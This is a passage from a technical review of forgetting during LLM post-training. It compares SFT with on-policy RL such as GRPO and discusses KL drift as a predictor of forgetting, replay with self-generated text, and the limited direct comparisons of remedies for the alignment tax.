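Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, compared SFT with GRPO on mathematics, science questions and software tool use. They trained dozens of versions of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct with different settings. GRPO used a reward for correct answers and no KL penalty. At the same accuracy on the new task, the GRPO models kept nearly all their earlier benchmark performance, while the SFT models lost a good deal.

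An experiment on the science task separated the effect of on-policy data from the effect of negative examples. A version of REINFORCE that trains only on the model's own correct answers caused about as little forgetting as GRPO. SimPO, a relative of DPO that compares correct and incorrect answers from other sources, caused about as much forgetting as SFT. The source of the answers therefore mattered more than whether the loss made incorrect answers less likely.

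Suppose a model gives three answers probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and only the second and third are correct. If training removes the wrong answer and keeps the proportions of the other two, the probabilities become 0, 0.6 and 0.4. The KL divergence of the new distribution from the old one is log 2, or 0.69, the lowest possible for a perfectly accurate model. If a teacher's data contains only the third answer, SFT moves the probabilities to 0, 0 and 1, and the divergence is log 5, or 1.61. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, policy-gradient training on a right-or-wrong reward converges to the perfectly accurate solution with the lowest divergence from the original model.

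Chen, Razin and colleagues (2026), in *Retaining by Doing*, found the same pattern with other models and tasks. Each cell in the next table gives the gain in accuracy on the trained task, then the average drop on other tasks, both in percentage points. A negative drop is an improvement. The SFT models were trained on answers from a 70-billion-parameter Llama model.

| Model and training | Following instructions | General knowledge | Countdown |
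|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, SFT | 25.2 / 27.8 | 11.1 / 38.5 | 25.5 / 36.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, REINFORCE | 17.8 / 7.7 | 8.6 / −0.1 | 7.5 / −0.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, GRPO | 18.4 / 3.4 | 14.6 / −0.2 | 60.4 / −0.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, SFT | 24.2 / 5.6 | 9.4 / 14.6 | 10.4 / 29.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, REINFORCE | 5.7 / 2.9 | 6.4 / −0.6 | 11.9 / −0.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, GRPO | 17.0 / 0.2 | 8.4 / 0.2 | 29.2 / −0.3 |

Removing the KL penalty from GRPO made little difference, except for Llama models trained to follow instructions. Some of the drops in performance after SFT are too large to be explained by lost knowledge. Llama's win rate in ordinary conversation fell from 41.6% to zero after SFT on Countdown, which suggests that the model now answers everything in the style of an arithmetic puzzle.

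Training need not be fully on-policy to limit forgetting. Chen and colleagues ran SFT on the model's own correct answers. Forgetting was mild or absent when they generated new answers at the start of each epoch, but severe when all the answers came from the initial model.

That last result seems to conflict with the theory in *RL's Razor*, because filtering the initial model's answers for correctness gives exactly the always-correct distribution closest to the initial model. The trained model probably did not match that distribution, since it saw at most five answers per prompt, for two epochs, and could overfit them. In the two small models where the researchers measured it, SFT on the filtered answers ended with a KL divergence from the initial model about 7 to 26 times that of GRPO.

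Neither study used a reward based on human preferences, and the benefit may be smaller with such a reward. A right-or-wrong reward leaves many equally good solutions, so training can settle on one close to the original model. A preference reward ranks every answer, and without a penalty the model keeps moving towards whichever scores highest. InstructGPT's plain PPO model trained on its own answers and still scored well below GPT-3 on reading comprehension.

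Developers can also try to limit drift by choosing which comparisons to train on, as Kim and colleagues do with BALIGN. However, word similarity to general data was not a reliable guide to which comparisons do less damage.

### Why drift predicts forgetting better than an angle

Shenfeld and colleagues looked for a quantity that predicts forgetting regardless of the training method. Their best candidate was the KL divergence KL(π₀ ‖ π) between the starting model π₀ and the trained model π, which is measured on prompts from the new task and so requires no old data.

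The most thorough test used a small image classifier that had learned to recognize both digits and clothing. The classifier then learned to tell even digits from odd ones, with any even digit accepted as the label for an even image, and forgetting was measured by how well it still recognized clothing. A curve fitted to the KL divergence explained 96% of the variation in forgetting, while measures of weight change explained between 34% and 58%. For the language models, KL divergence explained 71%.

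SFT on labels computed to solve the digit task with the least KL divergence from the base model caused less forgetting than reinforcement learning did. This suggests that forgetting depends more on the model's final output distribution than on the training algorithm.

We would expect something like this from the restoring-force argument. If the total change in the parameters, Δ, doubles without changing direction, the damage quadruples, but the cosine between d_LM and the next step along Δ stays the same. The cosine depends only on the directions at one moment, so it does not measure how far the parameters have moved.

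Drift and gradient conflict describe the same process. For small steps, the dot products between the raw language modeling gradient and the optimizer's actual updates add up to the total rise in the loss. This total would predict forgetting very well, at least as measured by loss. The usual published measures, conflict ratios and cosines, leave out the sizes of the gradients and updates, which the total depends on.

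KL divergence on the new task measures the damage only indirectly. For small changes, both grow with the square of Δ, but KL divergence weights each direction by its effect on the new prompts rather than on old text. The two agree when the new prompts and old text depend on similar parameters. If this account is right, a weight distance that uses sensitivities computed on the old task should predict forgetting even better, but it explained only 58% of the variation in the digit experiment. The changes there may have been too large for a local approximation, or the sensitivity estimates too crude.

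Chen and colleagues found a weaker link, with a correlation of 0.52 between KL divergence and forgetting in their two small models. GRPO always had the least of both, but among the SFT runs, higher divergence did not always come with more forgetting. For example, when they trained a 1-billion-parameter Llama model on general knowledge, the large teacher's answers produced a divergence of 48.4 and a drop of 28.9 points, while the initial model's own answers produced a lower divergence of 39.3 but a larger drop of 34.6 points.

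These results favor drift as a predictor, but only indirectly. Neither study measured gradient angles, so nobody has tested the two predictors on the same runs.

### Replay with text the model writes itself

PPO-ptx needs pretraining text, which most developers who start from an open model don't have. Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026) show in *Forgetting in Language Models* that the model can generate a substitute. They give a frozen copy of the model only the marker that begins a document and let it generate the rest. Although Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct is tuned for conversation, it then produces text such as the opening of a medical paper or Python code.

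On the replayed text, they compared the usual language modeling loss with the KL divergence between the frozen copy's next-token probabilities and those of the model in training. When the text comes from the frozen copy, the two losses differ only by a constant in expectation, so their gradients are the same on average. The KL version is less noisy because it uses the probability of every possible next token instead of one sampled token.

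The KL version could help with the noise that hides the language modeling gradient early in preference training. If training starts from the frozen copy, its gradient is exactly zero on every passage and grows only as the model drifts from that copy. In the three-token example, the dot product would have been zero instead of frequently indicating a conflict that wasn't there.

Marek and colleagues tested replay during supervised training, so they combined a language modeling loss with either a second language modeling loss or a KL penalty on old text. A 205-million-parameter model fine-tuned on mathematical text forgot least with KL replay, and replaying text the model had generated worked as well as replaying real pretraining text. With LoRA, the model learned less and forgot more than with full fine-tuning.

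They then trained Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct to write Verilog, a language for describing computer chips. KL replay almost eliminated the drop in scores on three knowledge benchmarks, whether the replayed text came from the model itself or from another model's pretraining corpus. Training on that corpus with the ordinary language modeling loss caused more forgetting than using no replay, probably because the model had to learn the new corpus as well as Verilog. A developer who adds a PTX term with borrowed web text could run into the same problem, and adjusting gradient angles would not correct a poor choice of text.

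Replay also has limits. Marek and colleagues trained models with 6 million parameters on English, then fine-tuned them on Spanish. A model pretrained on 20 tokens per parameter could learn Spanish without losing English, but one pretrained on 17,000 tokens per parameter had little spare capacity and had to trade one language for the other. No optimizer can remove this trade-off. However, most of their models had 46 million parameters or fewer, so it is unclear how much of the alignment tax in large models has this cause.

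### When replay changes the optimum

*A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan, 2026) analyzes replay in a model with two behaviors, old and new. The model already performs both correctly and only has to learn β, the share of its output that is old behavior. The assumption here is that the two behaviors never produce the same output.

Let β be the probability the model gives to its old behavior. SFT on new data alone minimizes −log(1 − β) plus a constant, which is lowest at β = 0, where the old behavior disappears. If replayed old data makes up a share λ of the training data, the loss becomes −λ log β − (1 − λ) log(1 − β), which is lowest at β = λ, so the share of replayed data determines how much of the old behavior survives.

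In reinforcement learning with a KL penalty, if the target distribution is assumed to contain a share α of old behavior, the loss is lowest when the share in the model's output, β, equals α. This holds with or without replay. Replay prevents batches that contain no old behavior by chance. If old behavior makes up 1% of the model's output, a batch of 64 responses has a 53% chance of containing none of it, and the update then looks like training on new data alone.

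The reinforcement learning result depends on a target that already includes the old behavior. In RLHF, the KL penalty adds that behavior to the target only for the preference prompts. The pretraining term in PPO-ptx adds other contexts, so it does change the optimum. This may be why the term helped OpenAI when a stronger KL penalty did not, and why a small amount of web text helped so much in Song and colleagues' experiments.

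### Direct comparisons and missing ones

Only a few of these remedies have met on the same model and data:

| Training | Better | Worse |
|---|---|---|
| OpenLLaMA-3B, supervised on high-reward answers | Averaging, on common sense and translation | Replay, which won on reading comprehension |
| OpenLLaMA-3B, PPO | Averaging | KL penalty |
| Qwen1.5 and Llama-3, DPO | Merging at every step, by a small margin | Averaging after training, KL penalty, LoRA |
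| Qwen2.5, checkable tasks | New answers from the model each epoch | Answers from the initial model or a teacher |
| Llama-3.2-1B, SFT on Verilog | KL replay | Language modeling loss on borrowed text |

The first three rows involve preference optimization. Averaging does better than a KL penalty in one study and about as well or worse in the other, so these rows do not support a single ranking. Comparing results across rows cannot provide one either, because the size of the tax and the baseline it is measured against both vary.

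Gradient methods are almost absent from these comparisons. Sun and colleagues tested OGPSA against a mixture of safety and general data, but only at one mixing ratio. No study in this section compares projection or an adaptive weight with model averaging across a range of α, or with KL replay on the model's own text during preference training. None of them averages a model already trained with PPO-ptx either, although the two remedies could easily be combined. The most useful next experiment would start from one model and one preference dataset, sweep γ with both kinds of replay loss, average each finished model with its starting point, and only then add projection to see whether it changes the trade-off curve.
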